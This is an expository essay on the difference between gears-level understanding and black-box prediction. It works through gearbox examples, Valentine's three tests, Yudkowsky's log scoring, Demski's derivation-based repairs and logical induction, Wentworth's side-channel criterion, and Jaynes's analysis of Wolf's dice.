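# Gears-level understanding and black-box prediction, and how they bear on model-based and model-free choice

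## A gearbox seen from outside and from inside

Gears-level understanding is knowledge of how a system's parts produce its behaviour. Black-box prediction means forecasting that behaviour from past inputs and outputs, with no account of the parts. A driver can predict that pressing the accelerator will make the car go faster without knowing how the engine works. A mechanic who can trace the effect of the pedal through the fuel supply, the pistons and the axle has gears-level understanding of the car, and will have some idea where to look when the pedal stops working.

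The term "gears-level" comes from the rationality community, a loose network of people who study how to reason and decide better and who publish much of their work on the forum LessWrong. Valentine (2017) introduced it there in *Gears in understanding*, using a box of gears as the main example. Psychologists and computer scientists make a seemingly similar distinction between model-based and model-free choice. Model-based choice means working out the consequences of each action from a model of the environment, while model-free choice means acting on values or tendencies learned from past reward, without working out consequences. The two distinctions are not the same, because a person can understand a machine in detail and still operate it by habit.

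### Models, variables and predictions

A model is a representation of how some of a system's variables depend on others. A variable is any feature that can take more than one value, such as the direction in which a gear turns or the position of a pedal. A prediction is a value, or a set of probabilities for several values, that someone derives from a model for a variable they have not yet observed.

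The person who builds a model chooses its variables. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby made this point in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) with a pendulum 40 centimetres long. When it is released from 30 degrees and measured every quarter of a second, its first three positions are 30, 10 and −24 degrees, where the minus sign means the other side. This suggests that −24 always follows 10. But when the pendulum is released from 10 degrees, it is at 3 degrees a quarter of a second later. The angle alone doesn't determine what happens next, because a pendulum swinging through 10 degrees is in a different state from one at rest there. Adding the angular velocity to the list of variables makes the predictions definite, while adding the mass of the bob doesn't help. Sometimes only a probability can be predicted definitely. Nobody can predict the colour of the next throw at roulette, but the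 chance of red stays at about a half.

According to Ashby, the idea of the black box came from electrical engineering. An engineer is given a sealed box with input and output terminals and has to work out what he can about what is inside. This sometimes happened literally, as when a secret, sealed bomb-sight went wrong and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it back for repair or scrap it. A child learning to work a door handle faces the same problem, because the child can see the handle and the latch but not the mechanism between them. A black-box model relates a system's inputs to its outputs and leaves out what lies between.

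### The box with its lid on

A sealed box has one gear sticking out on the left and another on the right. A crank turns the left gear counterclockwise. Which way does the right gear turn?

Valentine uses this box to bring out a property of models, which he describes as "how deterministically interconnected the variables of the model are". He means it as a property of the map and not of the match between map and territory. A road map with smudged lines is hard to use whether or not it has the roads in the right places. He offers three questions for finding out how much of the property a model has:

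1. Failure: if the model's prediction turned out false, how much else could you infer from that, and how precisely?
2. Variation: how incoherent is it to imagine that the model is accurate and yet one of its variables is different?
3. Recovery: if you knew the model was accurate but forgot the value of one variable, could you work it out again?

(The one-word names are only handles; Valentine numbers his tests.)

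With the lid on, an observer still has a rough model of the gearbox, in which the right gear will presumably rotate one way or the other with even odds. Now Joe looks inside and reports that it will turn clockwise. Valentine gives Joe no track record, so suppose he is right 90% of the time. He would then say "clockwise" nine times out of ten when that is true and one time out of ten when it isn't, so his report moves the odds of clockwise from 1 to 1 to 9 to 1. A second, equally reliable witness who looked separately and agreed would move them to 81 to 1. Joe's report alone makes the forecast good enough to profit from if others will still bet at even odds.

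The model still does badly on all three tests. If the gear turns counterclockwise, the observer learns that Joe has made one of his mistakes, and almost nothing else except whether the box holds an odd or even number of gears. Even that inference assumes the box holds a plain row of gears. Meshed gears turn in opposite directions, so the last gear in a row turns the same way as the first if the number of gears is odd, and the opposite way if it is even. The model does badly on variation because either direction fits everything the observer knows about the box. And an observer who forgets what Joe said can't work it out by thinking about the box, and has to ask Joe again.

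### The box with its lid off

Suppose we take off the lid and see five gears in a row, each meshing with the next. The crank turns the first gear counterclockwise, so the teeth on its right side move up. They push up the teeth on the left side of the second gear, turning it clockwise. The third gear turns counterclockwise, the fourth clockwise, and the fifth counterclockwise, not clockwise as Joe said.

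The variation test applies here because an observer cannot consistently believe that the five gears are as they look, that they turn as gears do, and that Joe is right. An observer who forgets which way the fourth gear turns can also recover the answer from the direction of either neighbour.

A wrong prediction now helps to locate the fault. If the fifth gear does turn clockwise, something in the picture is wrong, and only a limited number of faults could explain it. Valentine's example is a second gear mounted on a vertical track, so that it slides upward instead of rotating. It would push up the left side of the third gear and turn it clockwise, so the fourth would turn counterclockwise and the fifth clockwise, as observed. Or there may be a sixth gear hidden behind the third and fourth, linking them, in which case the third gear would still turn counterclockwise. Checking which way the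 third gear turns therefore distinguishes these two faults. If the fifth gear didn't move at all, we would instead suspect a gap between teeth or a gear loose on its axle. If we said only that "Gears work in mysterious ways", as Valentine puts it, we would have no such list of faults to check.

The same goes for Joe's mistake. He may have a definite but wrong picture of the box (perhaps he thinks one of the gears is on a track). He may have a vague picture, because he only counted the gears and got the number wrong. Or he may be lying. An observer can test the first two explanations by asking Joe about particular gears. If his answers fit neither, lying becomes much more likely, unless there is a fourth explanation that nobody has thought of.

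Valentine concludes from this that however many people agree with Joe, either all of them are wrong or the model is, and that this logic is immune to social pressure. The logic is correct, but it leaves open which of the two is wrong, and the number of people matters to that. Suppose an observer is 99% sure of having seen the gears correctly, and would consider both directions equally likely if the gears were not as they looked. Suppose also that the witnesses err independently and are each right 90% of the time. One report of "clockwise" lowers the observer's confidence in the model to about 95%, a second to 71%, and a third to 21%. An observer who has checked the mechanism tooth by tooth, and starts at 99.99%, is still at 96% after the same three reports.

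So three good witnesses can outweigh a fairly careful look at the gears, though an even more careful look can outweigh them. Valentine granted something close to this in the discussion under his post, where he wrote that defying a larger crowd takes stronger evidence for the model. The arithmetic still supports his claim about leverage, since time spent checking the gears helps more than time spent polling further witnesses. Real witnesses also seldom err independently, and three friends who all overlooked the same hidden gear provide little more evidence than one.

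### Having the rule without the gears

A person can also use a rule to always predict correctly which way the last gear turns. In *Context congruence*, Tamariz, Papa and colleagues (2023) showed 64 adults a row of seven gears on a screen and taught each of them two ways to find the last gear's direction. One was to point at each gear in turn, saying "clockwise, anticlockwise, clockwise" to the end of the row. The other was to count the gears and apply the odd-or-even rule. The two methods take about the same time and always give the same answer. People new to the problem usually discover the pointing method first, and children rarely find the counting rule at all.

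*Shuttling Between Depictive Models and Abstract Rules* (Schwartz and Black, 1996), which used gear problems of this kind in three experiments, describes one way people move from pointing to counting. They imagine the gears turning, notice a pattern, and form a rule that makes later problems simpler. Someone who worked out the odd-or-even rule this way can rebuild it after forgetting it, while someone who learned it from an instructor may not be able to, even though both give the same answers for any row of gears. Tamariz and colleagues studied how methods spread, not whether anyone understood them, but they found that participants were more likely overall to pass on the method an expert had taught them than the one they had learned from a peer.

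### The pupil who carries the one

Valentine's second example is a pupil adding 25 and 18 by the school method. Five and eight make 13, so the pupil writes down the 3 and puts a small 1 above the 2 of 25. A pupil can do this correctly for years without knowing what the 1 stands for.

The three tests concern what a pupil could work out, not what "understand" means, so they avoid a stock quarrel over this pupil in debates about mathematics teaching, which Valentine plainly finds tiresome. One side holds that a pupil who carries the one "because the teacher said so" doesn't really understand addition. The other side asks what is wrong with trusting somebody who knows the subject, and adds that proof is a social convention too, since the style of argument that satisfies topologists wouldn't satisfy analysts. The first side replies that nobody can make *e* equal 3 by agreeing on it.

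A second pupil, unlike the first, knows that the method adds ones and tens separately. This pupil sees 25 as two tens and five ones, and 18 as one ten and eight ones. Together they make three tens and thirteen ones. Ten of those ones make another ten, so the sum is four tens and three ones, or 43. Two single digits never total more than 18, or 19 with a one already carried in, so the figure to carry is never more than 1.

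Both pupils write 43. If they then count out 25 tokens and 18 tokens, combine the piles and get a different total, the pupil who follows the teacher can conclude that the method doesn't work for tokens, but has no way to find out why. The other is sure that somebody made a mistake in the sum or the count, and will do both again. The first pupil can easily imagine getting the right answers without ever carrying. This makes no sense to the second, who knows that leaving out the carried 1 gives 33, which is ten tokens short. If both forget the instruction to carry, the first can't finish the sum, but the second will see that thirteen ones don't fit in a single digit and will invent something equivalent to carrying.

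This example raises a difficulty that is harder to see with the gears. "Ones and tens are summed separately" is only the start of an explanation. A full proof would have to show, for instance, that every whole number breaks up into tens and fewer than ten ones in exactly one way, and many people who add without trouble couldn't supply it. The phrase is enough for someone who can fill in the rest, but for someone who can't, it is just another thing the teacher said. How well a model does on the tests therefore depends partly on what else the person using it knows and can derive, which is in tension with the idea that the tests measure a property of the model.

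Valentine treats the property as a matter of degree, on a scale that runs from a set of unconnected facts to a clear axiomatic system. To a stranger, the fact that his mother likes learning about history is unconnected to anything else, and the opposite would be just as easy to believe. Valentine could make a decent guess at it from what else he knows about her, and if it proved false he would start to wonder why she likes working with herbs and spending time with her family. Still, he couldn't say what she is feeling at this moment. A correct belief can also be poorly connected to the rest of what someone knows. Many people know that a spinning gyroscope hung by one end swings round instead of falling, yet can imagine it falling in a world with exactly the same physics. Newton's laws rule that out, so their model of rotation is missing some gears.

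### Where the idea came from, and what Valentine left open

The post grew out of a short class at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning. Sabien (2021), in *Participant Handbook*, the centre's reference book for people who have attended, gives the class in two pages with the same closed and open box. He contrasts what people know from trusted sources with what they know from seeing why things could not be otherwise, and advises readers to check which of these they have in a given case. (People tend to overrate how well they understand everyday devices.)

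The printed version of the class contains an error. Someone turns the left gear downward, an onlooker predicts that the right gear will go upward, and the prediction is treated as wrong. In a row with an odd number of gears, as in Valentine's version, the prediction is correct, because the two end gears turn the same way, and down on the outer left edge and up on the outer right edge are both counterclockwise. A reader of the online edition reported the error after working through the gears, as the class teaches, and the online text now has "downward".

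Valentine has traced the class to something he noticed in Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong. Yudkowsky believed that the long Harry Potter fan fiction he was writing could do real good in the world. His critics took the outside view, forecasting from how similar cases had turned out, and thought this very unlikely. Valentine warns that he may be misremembering, but he recalls that Yudkowsky was unmoved because he could see the steps by which a story holds readers, changes some of them and spreads. Valentine wanted to know what kind of perception lets a person resist social pressure when the others are wrong but not when they are right. Judging by the figures above, a gears-level model does this only as far as its owner has checked it against the world.

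Valentine warns in the post that there are probably more than three tests. When a reader wrote that he was still confused about what "gears-ness" was, Valentine replied that he was too, and that he had no very precise definition. He allowed that the recovery test might be redundant, but kept it because it is sometimes the easier one to run. LessWrong's reference page on the term, *Gears-Level*, repeats the warning that the tests don't fully define it, and includes a later definition by John Wentworth based on what an observer would find on opening the box.

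Valentine was firm that having gears is different from being a good model, and he says he deliberately left accuracy aside for most of the post. An observer can have a tight model with five gears and be wrong because there are six. A loose model can also be the right one to act on. He expected his mother to like a book he was thinking of buying her, but could just as easily tell a story in which she didn't care for it. He saw no reason in that to stop using his model of her, since most models don't connect all the way down to physics and people have to manage with them. He disliked the pressure he had sometimes felt among rationalists not to talk about models that lack gears, but he thought it was dangerous not to notice when a model lacks them.

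Several readers suggested that Valentine simply meant a causal model, one that describes causes and effects and so lets a person predict what would happen if they changed something. He was wary of the word "causal" because the pupil who carries the one also has a causal model, in which doing what authorities say makes things come out right. Something is wrong with that model as an account of addition, but he could not say what without circularity.

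## When a prediction can be derived

Under one family of definitions, a person understands a prediction if they can derive it. A pupil who carries the one only because the teacher said so gets the right sum but can't show why it has to be right, and so doesn't understand it by these definitions. They grew out of an older and simpler idea, that a good explanation gives a high probability to what actually happens.

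### Scoring an explanation

In *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, Yudkowsky (2005) tells a fable about physics students whose teacher shows them a metal plate beside a hot radiator. The students touch it and find the near side cool and the far side warm. When the teacher asks them to write down why, some suggest air currents and others strange patterns of metal in the plate. The teacher had turned the plate round before they came in. None of the students writes that what they felt seems impossible.

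"Air currents" is a poor explanation because it would have fitted a plate with a warm near side just as well. To rule out explanations like this, Yudkowsky treats probability as a lump of clay that a forecaster has to divide among the possible outcomes. Putting more clay on one outcome leaves less for the others, so the forecaster can't claim afterwards to have expected all of them.

The forecaster also needs a reason to divide the clay honestly. Suppose a light flashes red six times in ten, and blue and green twice each. If the forecaster earns a dollar multiplied by the probability they gave to the colour that came up, honest probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% earn 44 cents a flash on average, while claiming to be certain of red earns 60 cents. Several other rules do reward honesty, including one based on the squared error. Yudkowsky chooses among them by requiring the total to stay the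 same whether two flashes count as two predictions or as one. A forecaster who gives green 60% on the first flash, and then gives blue 25% on the second, has given that pair of flashes 15%, because the two probabilities multiply. The score has to turn this multiplication into addition, which is what a logarithm does:

score = log₂ (probability given to what happened)

Green then scores −0.74 bits and blue scores −2 bits, which add up to −2.74 bits, the score for 15%. A forecaster who was certain and right scores 0, and each halving of the probability lowers the score by one bit.

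Yudkowsky applies this to the last two digits of the price of a bag of walnuts. One theory puts 90% on 51 and spreads the rest evenly over the other 99 numbers. Another puts 90% on the fifties as a group, which comes to 9% for each number from 50 to 59. A third treats all hundred numbers as equally likely. The scores, worked out here to two decimals, are:

| Theory | Probability of 51 | Score if the price ends in 51 | Total score for 52, 51 and 58 |
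|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 51 | 90% | −0.15 | −20.05 |
| In the fifties | 9% | −3.47 | −10.42 |
| Any number | 1% | −6.64 | −19.93 |

If the price ends in 51, the precise theory and the vague one have both made a correct 90% prediction. The precise theory still gains on the vague one by a factor of ten, or 3.32 bits, because it assigned the full 90% to 51. But if three visits to the shop give 52, 51 and 58, the vague theory is far ahead, and the precise theory does slightly worse than complete ignorance.

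Scores are meaningful only in comparison with other scores. Someone who believes a coin is fair will score −20 bits on any sequence of twenty flips. That score is bad only if someone else did better, which nobody did unless they wrote down the right sequence beforehand.

A technical explanation, in Yudkowsky's sense, concentrates its probability on precise outcomes in advance. The heat equation would have given the students one. They could have measured the temperature at a few points and derived it at the others, and they might have worked out that the plate had been the other way round a couple of minutes earlier. But a forecaster can score well without deriving anything, because the score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome.

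Yudkowsky admits that his standard is too strict, and gives Darwin as an example. In the nineteenth century, the theory of natural selection made hardly any numerical predictions, while physicists could calculate that the Sun had enough gravitational energy to burn for about 40 million years. Evolution seemed to need far longer. The vaguer theory was right, and the physicists' figure was too low because they didn't know about nuclear reactions. Yudkowsky calls theories like Darwin's "semitechnical" and thinks that enough rough but correct predictions can establish them.

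Biologists once explained living things by a vital force, the *élan vital*. He also objects that this explanation has "no moving parts", which is a different fault from vagueness and one his score can't measure. If a vitalist had somehow attached an accurate table of predictions to the words *élan vital*, the table would have scored very well, but the vital force would still have had no parts.

### The Great Master

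Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational belief, based his 2018 reply to Yudkowsky on a case of this sort. A Great Master makes detailed predictions and is always right. A follower who believes every prediction can score almost 0 bits on the price of walnuts, the weather and everything else without knowing how any of it works. He is in the same position as the observer who relied on Joe's report about the gearbox, except that Joe is sometimes wrong.

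Demski concludes that predictive power and understanding differ. He agrees on this with the physicist David Deutsch, who thinks understanding means having good explanations.

Demski rejects the idea that the follower's fault is a failure to reason as a proper Bayesian, someone who assigns probabilities to all the possibilities and revises them by the rules of probability theory. An ideal Bayesian has a probability for every combination of what the Master says and what then happens. One hypothesis open to such a reasoner rules out every combination in which the Master is wrong, without giving any mechanism that would keep him right. It would start with a low probability and gain probability as its rivals lost bits. Trusting the Master would then be a sound response to the evidence, but the Bayesian would understand no more than the follower does.

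Demski's first repair is to require that anyone who has the model can work out what it predicts without further information. For example, five flips of a fair coin can produce 32 equally likely sequences, 10 of which contain exactly three heads, so the probability of exactly three heads is 10/32, or about 31%. Anyone who knows the model can calculate that figure, even though the outcome of the flips is uncertain.

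Only the Master can say what "the Master is always right" predicts for next Tuesday. A follower trusts the hypothesis but can't derive its predictions himself. In discussion, Demski compared this to having a program's source code in a language one can't run.

This requirement separates how definite a prediction is from how narrow it is. The usual model of a die spreads its probability evenly over six faces, as widely as possible, yet Demski counts it as very gears-like. The Master's announcements are very narrow, but his followers have nothing definite until he makes them. Definiteness also protects people from hindsight, since they can't argue about what a model would have predicted if anyone can calculate it.

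### The Doctrines and the law of fall

Now suppose the Master publishes a fixed set of Doctrines. His followers memorise them, and anyone who applies them correctly gets the right answer, but they are a jumble of rules with no common theme. Demski compares them to the equations of a physics textbook converted into tables of numbers and taken to the Middle Ages, with instructions for using the tables but no explanation of where the numbers came from.

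The Doctrines meet the requirement that anyone can compute the prediction, but they explain nothing. They also fail the recovery test in *Gears in understanding*, because a follower who forgets one Doctrine can't work it out from the others.

A small example shows what the followers are missing. Without air resistance, a stone dropped from a cliff falls 4.9 metres in one second, 19.6 in two, 44.1 in three and 78.4 in four. Someone who knows the law of fall, that the distance in metres is 4.9 times the square of the time in seconds, can restore any of these figures if it is erased. The third, for example, must be 4.9 × 9, which is 44.1. The same person would notice if someone had miscopied it as 41.4. A list of four friends' house numbers, 31, 7, 58 and 12, may be completely accurate, and anyone can use it to deliver a letter. But if the 58 is erased, the other three numbers don't help to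 restore it, and somebody has to go and look at the door.

In his second repair, Demski compares understanding to knowing a proof. People can believe a theorem because they saw it in a textbook or have a strong intuition that it must be true, but on this view they don't have the gears until they can prove it. He applies the comparison at two levels.

A person may be able to derive a prediction from a model, as when someone uses the law of fall to get 44.1 metres, or they may also be able to derive the model itself. A falling stone gains 9.8 metres per second of speed every second, so after *t* seconds its speed is 9.8*t*. Since it started from rest and gained speed steadily, its average speed so far is half of that, 4.9*t*. Multiplying by the time gives the distance, 4.9*t*². Someone who has only memorised the law can recalculate a distance they have forgotten, but if they forget the law,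 they can't rebuild it as someone who knows this derivation can.

Demski describes a model as "made out of gears" if a person can see how each prediction follows within it, and as "made by gears" if a person can see how the model was arrived at. He matches these properties to two of Valentine's tests. If a model has the first property, it is incoherent to imagine one variable being different while the rest stay the same. If it also has the second, a person can recover a missing part of it.

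If the Doctrines are axioms, a follower who can apply them sees every derivation, but if the Master derived them from premises he has kept to himself, the follower sees none of the derivations that matter. Demski thinks the second reading is far more natural. At the least, we want a theory to be the simplest one that fits all the observations, and a jumble of unrelated rules is very unlikely to be that.

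Demski's less fanciful example is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, that a training procedure adjusts until the program does its task well. Anyone with the weights can calculate the network's output exactly. But another engineer who knew all the principles behind the network would get different weights unless they copied the data, the starting values, the size of the network and the training procedure. Even with a perfect copy, the engineer wouldn't know why the network had to come out as it did. Demski contrasts this with understanding the task well enough to see why almost any network that does it well must have certain structures.

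"Seeing the derivation" has to mean more than being able to produce the conclusion, since people can reach their own conclusions just by thinking. An interior designer may know at once where the sofa should go but cite only long experience when the client asks why. In a sense, the designer is running the relevant program, but can't explain it to others and may not be able to repeat it next year. Demski therefore ties the idea to explicitness, so that a model is more gears-like the more reliably other people can reproduce its results.

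One benefit of a derivation is that it is almost as trustworthy when it comes from somebody who badly wants to persuade. A mathematician who is already sure of a conjecture may look for a proof only to convince colleagues, but if the proof is valid, it still gives them a good reason to believe the conjecture. Arguments from physical principles are nearly as hard to distort to fit a desired conclusion, though arguments about interior design are much easier to distort.

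### Paying for predictions in a market

Defining understanding by derivation conflicts with ordinary probability theory, which assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of their beliefs. Such a reasoner, given the axioms, would also know all the theorems and have nothing left to derive. Demski therefore turned to logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to statements one hasn't yet had time to prove or refute. The theory came out of work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded.

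Mathematicians, for instance, have long studied the number of ways to cut a polygon into triangles by drawing lines between its corners. A hexagon can be cut in 14 ways and a twelve-sided polygon in 16,796. These numbers follow from the definition, so the hypothesis "draw every possible cut and count them" already gives the right answer a probability of 100%, and no formula could improve on it by Yudkowsky's score. Mathematicians were still glad to find a formula, because it gives them 16,796 in a few lines of arithmetic, without any drawing.

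Logical induction makes sense of this by rewarding speed. In place of hypotheses, it has a market where many programs buy and sell shares in mathematical statements. A share pays one dollar if its statement proves true and nothing if it proves false, and its price serves as the current probability. Near one million, about one whole number in 14 is prime. If shares in "this number is prime" sell for 20 cents for numbers in that range, a program that uses the one-in-14 rule can sell them and gain about 13 cents on each, on average. Once its selling pushes the price down to 7 cents, it can earn nothing more from the rule. If other programs then find a better way to pick out primes, it will lose money by pulling prices back to 7 cents. A program can also stay out of questions it knows nothing about, whereas a Bayesian hypothesis has to give a probability to every observation.

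A market like this can't reward a theory for explaining old evidence. By the nineteenth century astronomers knew that Mercury's point of closest approach to the Sun shifts by about 5,600 seconds of arc per century, as seen from the Earth, while Newton's theory gave 5,557. Einstein's general theory of relativity later accounted for the difference, and most people feel that this counted in its favour. But a share in a fact that everyone already knows costs the full dollar, so nobody can profit by buying it.

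Yudkowsky's essay answers the Bayesian by calling the rule that predictions must come first "a moral custom and not a theorem". The probability that a hypothesis gives to an event doesn't depend on when somebody works it out, and people need the custom only because they are prone to adjust their hypotheses after the fact. The market builds this custom into its mechanism. This treatment seems right for a friend who says "I saw that coming" after every rise and fall in share prices, but it seems harsh on Einstein, and Demski said he was still somewhat puzzled by it.

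He offered a partial solution, which he credited to Sam Eisenstat. A trader can't earn anything from a new hypothesis that fits old facts, but it can bet beforehand on a method of producing hypotheses. It might bet that a certain procedure will produce a hypothesis that fits the known facts, and that this hypothesis will also predict new facts well. If those bets succeed, the trader will have money to bet on the procedure's next hypothesis, even though that hypothesis hasn't yet predicted anything. The trader must specify the procedure exactly and in advance, so that nobody can adjust it later to suit the results. Proof is such a procedure. A trader can bet early on that statements with proofs will turn out true, and if it wins, market prices can come to reflect new proofs.

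Demski took this to suggest that gears-like reasoning has an advantage over other kinds, because it can gain credibility from old evidence. The argument supports the weaker claim that explicit methods have an advantage over improvised ones, much as they did under Demski's first repair. The trader needs a procedure that it can specify beforehand and check afterwards, and both "look it up in the Doctrines" and "open the envelope that the Master sealed last year" qualify. A jumble of rules can also succeed in the market, provided the rules work.

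Demski didn't claim much more than this. He wrote that the traders in logical induction don't appear to care about gears, that his argument only came close to favouring gears, and that all of it was still very informal. In a later essay, *Radical Probabilism*, he called the 2018 post speculative and said it had left parts of the problem of old evidence open. He had hoped it would lead to new practical tools, such as a successor to Bayesian networks (diagrams that show which variables depend directly on which), but he still had none to offer.

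### Derivation without insight

Even without the market, the comparison with proof has weak points, and Demski named several. One is that people can swap axioms and theorems. The law of fall can be derived from a stone's steady gain in speed, but the steady gain can also be derived from the law. The law gives distances of 4.9, 14.7, 24.5 and 34.3 metres for the first, second, third and fourth seconds, each 9.8 metres more than the last, and with a little calculus it also gives the steady gain in speed. Both derivations are valid. Most people would say that the stone covers those distances because it speeds up steadily, not the reverse, but they can't get that from the idea of a derivation.

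With the Doctrines, Demski could appeal to simplicity to decide what should count as an axiom. That doesn't help much here, because the two starting points are about equally simple. It also means that the Doctrines example relied more on simplicity than on derivation.

The two levels shift in the same way. The law of fall shows where the model comes from if someone regards the table of distances as the model, but if they regard the law as the model, the table is only a set of its predictions. The steady gain in speed of 9.8 metres per second every second can itself be derived from Newton's law of gravitation and the mass and size of the Earth. Demski accepts that such derivations have no natural stopping place. The concepts people use ultimately depend on the workings of their brains, which they can't inspect, so nobody ever has a gears-level understanding of everything their models rest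 on.

A more serious difficulty is that people can follow a proof without gaining any insight from it. The distances covered in successive seconds are in the proportions 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the running totals of those odd numbers are the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16. The proof that this always happens is that the first total is 1², and adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, to *n*² always gives (*n* + 1)². A reader can check every step and still wonder what odd numbers have to do with squares. It helps to lay out nine dots in a three-by-three square. To make it four by four, you add three dots along one side, three along the next and one in the corner, which makes seven, the next odd number.

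Demski allows for this by making understanding a matter of degree. At one end of his scale, a reader follows each step of a proof but finds the route almost random, and at the other, the reader sees the proof as an obvious use of a familiar technique. This matches experience but is awkward for a definition. Both readers have a complete derivation, and they differ in whether they see why it works, which is close to what the definition was supposed to explain.

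Demski thinks the best strategy uses both knowledge that one can derive and knowledge that one can't. In an example from *Radical Probabilism*, a person consults a metallurgist and an anthropologist to find out whether humans or aliens made an ancient object. The person can combine the experts' judgements by multiplying odds, as with the witnesses to the gearbox, without following either expert's reasoning, but might need to look at the reasoning to tell whether the judgements are independent.

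A last doubt is that someone could derive predictions without knowing what causes the outcome. Demski used the medieval tables as an example of something opaque, but a patient scholar given the table for falling stones might divide every distance by the first one, get 1, 4, 9 and 16, and recognise the squares. The scholar could then restore any smudged entry, extend the table to ten seconds and teach the rule to others. Anyone could check the derivations of all these predictions, but the scholar would still have no idea what makes a stone fall.

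## Claims about what is inside the box

John Wentworth, another LessWrong writer, wrote in *Gears vs Behavior* (2019) that gears-level models "make falsifiable predictions about the internals of a system", separate from any predictions about its outward behaviour. Such a model could predict a machine's behaviour perfectly and still be proved wrong by what someone found inside. The scholar who found the squares in the table of falling stones has no gears in Wentworth's sense, because he can check his rule only against more falling stones.

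### Three gears or five

Wentworth imagines a prediction contest in which hundreds of teams get hundreds of thousands of measurements from a gearbox with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. Several of the best teams merge their entries into one program that predicts the wheel's rotation very precisely, but the program doesn't help anyone find out whether the box holds three gears or five.

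Leaving aside friction and loose teeth, no amount of data on the crank and the wheel will show whether a box has three gears or five, because the two boxes behave alike. Suppose the crank turns a gear with 20 teeth and the wheel sits on a gear with 40. One turn of the crank moves 20 teeth past the first point of contact. Each gear in between passes on exactly 20 teeth, whatever its size, so the wheel makes half a turn. The number of gears affects only the wheel's direction, which is the same in both boxes because three and five are both odd.

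Wentworth concludes that a model is not a full gears-level model if someone can learn all of it from a system's behaviour. To tell whether a box contains three gears or five, an observer needs a side channel, which is evidence about a system's insides that doesn't come from its inputs and outputs. The obvious way to get this evidence is to open the box, but weighing or X-raying it might also work.

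Evidence from a side channel, such as a look at the gears, also helps to predict behaviour. Someone who has seen the gears can predict how the wheel will turn before anyone turns the crank. They also have some basis for predicting what will happen if a motor drives the crank faster than any hand could, or if somebody flips a switch on the lid for the first time. Wentworth's main real-world example was a statistical link between inflation and unemployment that stopped holding once central banks tried to exploit it.

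The definition requires a model to include claims about the insides of the box, but like Valentine's tests, it doesn't require them to be true. As worded, it is too broad. Suppose we add to the contest's program the claim that the box is lined with green felt. The new model meets the definition, since it still predicts the wheel perfectly and opening the box could prove it wrong, but the added claim doesn't help anyone understand the gearbox.

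Wentworth closed this gap in his later summary of the essay, where he wrote that a gears-level model has internal structure which itself makes predictions. The felt doesn't qualify, because it plays no part in turning the wheel. He also thought this explained why Valentine's three tests go together, which Valentine had left open. An observer can recover a forgotten direction, or narrow down a fault after a wrong prediction, because the model's parts constrain one another.

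### What the outside gives away

The box's outward behaviour gives some evidence about what is inside it. For example, if the box contained a flywheel, a heavy wheel that keeps spinning when the drive slackens, the output wheel's speed would depend on what the crank did earlier as well as on what it is doing now.

To test for this, we can pick out all the moments when the crank was turning 60 times a minute, and sort them by whether it had been going faster or slower just before. If the output wheel turns at 30 in both groups, earlier cranking tells us nothing more once we know the present cranking. If it averages 33 in the first group and 27 in the second, something in the box is storing motion. A box without memory satisfies this equation, where P stands for probability and the bar means "given":

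P(wheel now | crank now, crank earlier) = P(wheel now | crank now)

Statisticians call this conditional independence and combine many such tests to infer causal graphs, which are diagrams of what affects what. Ashby's pendulum fails the same kind of test because an earlier angle shows which way it is swinging and how fast.

If the box passes the test, it probably has no flywheel. Wentworth adds that there might still be one that is small or has little connection to the output wheel. A large flywheel could also escape notice if rigid gears join it to the crank, because it could then turn only at a speed set by the crank, and a record of speeds would show no memory. The person turning the crank would notice it immediately, because the crank would be hard to start and stop. The conclusions we can draw about the inside of the box from its behaviour therefore depend on which inputs and outputs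 we have measured.

### Wolf's dice

People can infer more than this from behaviour if they already know a lot about how the thing was made. In the middle of the nineteenth century, the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times and recorded every result. His white die came up as follows:

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times rolled | 3,246 | 3,449 | 2,897 | 2,841 | 3,635 | 3,932 |

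A fair die would show each face about 3,333 times, give or take about 53 by chance. Wolf's die showed almost 600 more sixes than that. In *Wolf's Dice*, Wentworth calculated that these counts are about 10⁵⁰ times more probable if the die had some unknown bias than if it was fair. The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that the experiments led to only one conclusion, that Wolf's dice were "very ill made". The blog *Another Runner in the Night* reproduces the passage.

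The physicist E. T. Jaynes, who returned to Wolf's data in *Concentration of Distributions at Entropy Maxima* (1979), wanted to know in what way they were ill made. According to Wentworth, he drew on three pieces of prior knowledge:

- A die is roughly a cube, so any bias should come from a physical asymmetry. Its opposite faces are 1 and 6, 2 and 5, and 3 and 4.
- The maker digs out the pips. The six face therefore loses more material than the one face, which moves the centre of mass slightly towards the one and makes the six come up more often. Five should beat two for the same reason, and four should beat three.
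- Jaynes guessed that the maker's last cut would be the hardest to get right. One axis would then differ in length from the other two, and the two faces at its ends would differ in frequency from the other four.

The counts fit this well. Faces 1 and 6 came up 7,178 times in total, and faces 2 and 5 came up 7,084 times, a gap of 94 that chance could easily produce. Faces 3 and 4 came up only 5,738 times, so the 3–4 axis differs from the other two. Face 6 came up 686 more times than face 1, and face 5 came up 186 more times than face 2, as we would expect from the pips. Face 4 came up 56 fewer times than face 3, which is the opposite of what we would expect but well within chance.

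Wentworth repeated the analysis with a slightly different method. For each model, he calculated the probability of Wolf's exact counts, averaging over any frequencies the model didn't specify.

| Model of the white die | Probability of Wolf's counts |
|---|---|
| All faces equally likely | 6.3 × 10⁻⁷⁰ |
| Faces 3 and 4 differ from the other four | about 10⁻²⁸ |
| Every face may have any probability | 3.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
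| Faces 3 and 4 differ, and 1 differs from 6 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The last model, the physical one, does about 6,000 times better than the model that allows any bias, even though the flexible model could match any set of counts. A model has a fixed amount of probability to distribute, which Yudkowsky compares to a lump of clay. The flexible model has to spread it over every possible set of frequencies, while the physical model puts most of it near those that a slightly lopsided cube would produce.

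Wentworth slightly overstates the case in saying that the odd axis and the pips together explain all of the bias. If the effect of the pips is proportional to the number dug out, five should have come up about 410 more times than two, which is three-fifths of six's lead over one. It came up only 186 more times, so some smaller fault may remain.

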